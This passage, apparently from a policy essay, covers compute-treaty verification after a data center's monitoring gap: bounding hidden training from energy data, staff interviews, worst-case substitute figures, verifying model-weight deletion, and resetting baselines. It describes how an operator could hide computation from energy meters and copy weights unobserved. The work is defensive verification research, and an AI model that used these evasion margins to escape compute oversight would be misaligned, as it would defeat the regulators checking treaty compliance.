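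If each chip at full load draws 700 watts above the idle figure and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, each operation takes 1.75 picojoules. The missing 15 MWh would be enough for 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of the draft treaty's limit for further training of an older model.

A cautious verifier would also allow for the declared work having used only half as much energy as expected, which Kimpson and colleagues' range implies is possible. That would leave 37.5 MWh for hidden work. They also found that hidden 16-bit work could use as little as 0.76 picojoules per operation. These figures are for the A100 and would differ for an H100, but they show how quickly the estimate of hidden work grows.

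| Assumption | Energy left for hidden work | Most hidden computing |
|---|---|---|
| Typical energy per operation throughout | 15 MWh | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| Declared work used half the expected energy; hidden work was cheap | 37.5 MWh | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Verifier re-runs the declared work and knows its energy use to within 5% | 17.3 MWh | 8.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| The same, but idle energy might be 4.1 MWh lower | 21.4 MWh | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP |

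In the second row, the limit is the time available on the chips. There was enough energy for 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but even at 60% of peak speed the site could not have done that much computation on top of the declared work.

Ten hours was too short for the site to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit for a new model, but the verifier cannot exclude a breach of the 10²³ FLOP limit for older ones. The remaining 15 MWh does not prove a breach either, because failed jobs, engineers' tests or extra cooling on a hot night could account for it. Copying a model uses almost no energy, so the meter provides no evidence about whether one was stolen.

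Re-running the declared work brings the estimate in the third row below the limit, but Kimpson and colleagues say the verifier must know the clock speed at which the original work ran, because a chip uses more energy per operation at a higher clock speed and voltage. They say no method of observing that speed is ready for use, and that re-running adds almost nothing without one. At present, the verifier would therefore be left with the estimate in the second row.

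Their general results are also discouraging about relying on a meter alone. They cautiously estimated that if the verifier knew only the energy use and the declared number format, an A100 could do hidden work equal to up to 1.16 times its full capacity in that format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. In a test, they hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity while matching an honest run's energy use. The estimated limit fell from 1.16 to 0.34 if the verifier could re-run the declared work at a known clock speed, and to 0.059 with further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle state.

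### Asking the people who were there

Interviews are most useful once the verifier knows which hours it cannot explain, because it can then ask specific questions. A night-shift technician will find it harder to evade a question about whether the servers in one hall were busy at four in the morning than one about whether the company cheats. The verifier should still arrange the interviews on the first day, before memories fade or colleagues agree on a story.

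According to Baker and colleagues, the people likely to know about undeclared work at a known site include the engineers who did it, the staff who manage the cluster, and anyone who altered a permitted job to cover it up. The managers who ordered it would know too, but have more reason to lie. Every visit to the verifier should last the same amount of time, so that the employer cannot identify an informant by how long they talked.

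One truthful employee could explain the missing 15 MWh, while a dozen employees who say they noticed nothing would provide less information, particularly if the operator confined the work to a few loyal people.

### Filling missing hours with high figures

Some computing will usually remain unexplained when the investigation ends, and the verifier has to enter a figure for it. American air pollution rules offer a model. Power plants must measure their sulphur dioxide continuously and report a substitute value when a monitor fails. eCFR's *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* makes these values less favourable to the plant as the monitor becomes less reliable.

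| Share of time with monitor data | Substitute for a short gap | Substitute for a longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after, up to 24 hours | At least the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after, up to 8 hours | At least the 95th percentile |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
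| Below 80% | Highest value the plant could produce | The same |

Such a rule prevents an operator from gaining by letting a monitor fail, and nobody has to prove bad intent. It also gives operators a reason to prepare, because under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a plant needs no substitute values for hours that an approved backup monitor recorded.

A data center would need a stricter version. Sulphur emissions during a missing hour probably resemble those in the hours around it, but an operator can start a hidden training run the moment the monitors stop, and averaging the neighbouring hours would hide it. The thresholds are also far too generous, because a site with 100,000 H100s whose monitors worked 95% of the time could perform 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP unobserved in a year. To judge the danger, the verifier should count every missing hour at the chips' full capacity, less whatever other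 evidence can account for. Sliding scales are better suited to fees, which could rise once a site's monitors worked less than, say, 99.9% of the time.

The objection to substitution is that it punishes the victims of attacks. If a foreign drone destroyed a company's monitors, computing the company may never have done would be counted against its allowance, and a rival could use up that allowance by jamming the company's instruments. Full-capacity figures can also look like an accusation. Ten missing hours would put the site with 10,000 chips over the limit for older models even if every chip was switched off.

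The pollution rules deal with a similar unfairness by allowing lower figures if a plant can show that its emission controls were working. An operator could claim a lower figure if the electricity supplier confirmed that the building had no power, or if inspectors found their seals intact on unplugged network equipment. A victim without such evidence should keep the high figure but pay no fee. The verifier could send extra inspectors for a few months instead of cutting the company's future computing.

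### Copies that nobody can rule out

A substitute value for missing data cannot represent the theft of a model. Even if every chip were present and all the energy use were explained, somebody could still have copied the model file during the gap.

Cankaya describes how to show that a particular machine no longer holds a model. A verifier fills all of the machine's memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine can return them quickly without help from another computer, it has no room left for anything else. Clearing the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and clearing their internal drives would take hours.

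But the method works only on machines that the verifier knows about, and someone could hide a copy of a model on a drive in another country. A two-terabyte drive, large enough for two copies of a leading open model, cost about $90 in 2024, according to figures that Baker and colleagues cite.

Barnett considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem that even careful records would not solve. Training spreads many copies of a model across many chips and saves more along the way. Tamper-proof logs of every copy might still miss weights that somebody extracted by measuring a chip's physical emissions, which the developer could do more easily than an outsider. If a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett would have governments monitor what the developer's chips run from then on and watch for anyone sending the weights elsewhere. He accepts that a copy may already be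 elsewhere.

What was stored at the site matters more than the length of the gap. If the site held only models that anyone can download, copying them changes nothing. But if it held a secret model that could help design biological weapons, the verifier should assume after even a 13-minute gap that a copy exists, and look for signs that someone is using it.

### Accepting a new baseline

Bean and colleagues call for full re-verification of nuclear material when confidence falls too low, and this can largely resolve the uncertainty. At a data center, recounting the chips and installing new monitors establishes only the present state of the site, not what the chips did during the gap.

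The verifier should still accept a new baseline fairly quickly. The baseline needs a complete chip count, monitors that have passed their tests and a written upper bound on the computing that could have gone undetected during the gap. Waiting for a full explanation would leave the site either shut or badly monitored, and the evidence needed for one may no longer exist. The verifier can reasonably stop actively searching once it has sampled the surviving records, compared the energy figures and interviewed the relevant staff, and no remaining check could change how it treats the site.

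Accepting the baseline should not clear the operator. The permanent entry for the gap should list its start and end, the instruments that failed, the models stored at the site, the most computing the gap could have hidden, and the cause, if known. The hashes and sealed equipment should stay in storage, because better software may later find something in them and an employee may come forward after leaving the company.

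For the site with 10,000 H100s, an entry of this kind and normal monitoring would probably be enough. A ten-hour gap at Colossus 2 could hide 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 21 times the draft treaty's limit for a new model. If no other evidence accounted for that time, the verifier would also need lasting precautions, such as closer monitoring of the models the company runs and regular searches for undeclared chips. Refusing a new baseline makes sense mainly when chips are missing or the operator still keeps inspectors out, because then the gap has not ended.
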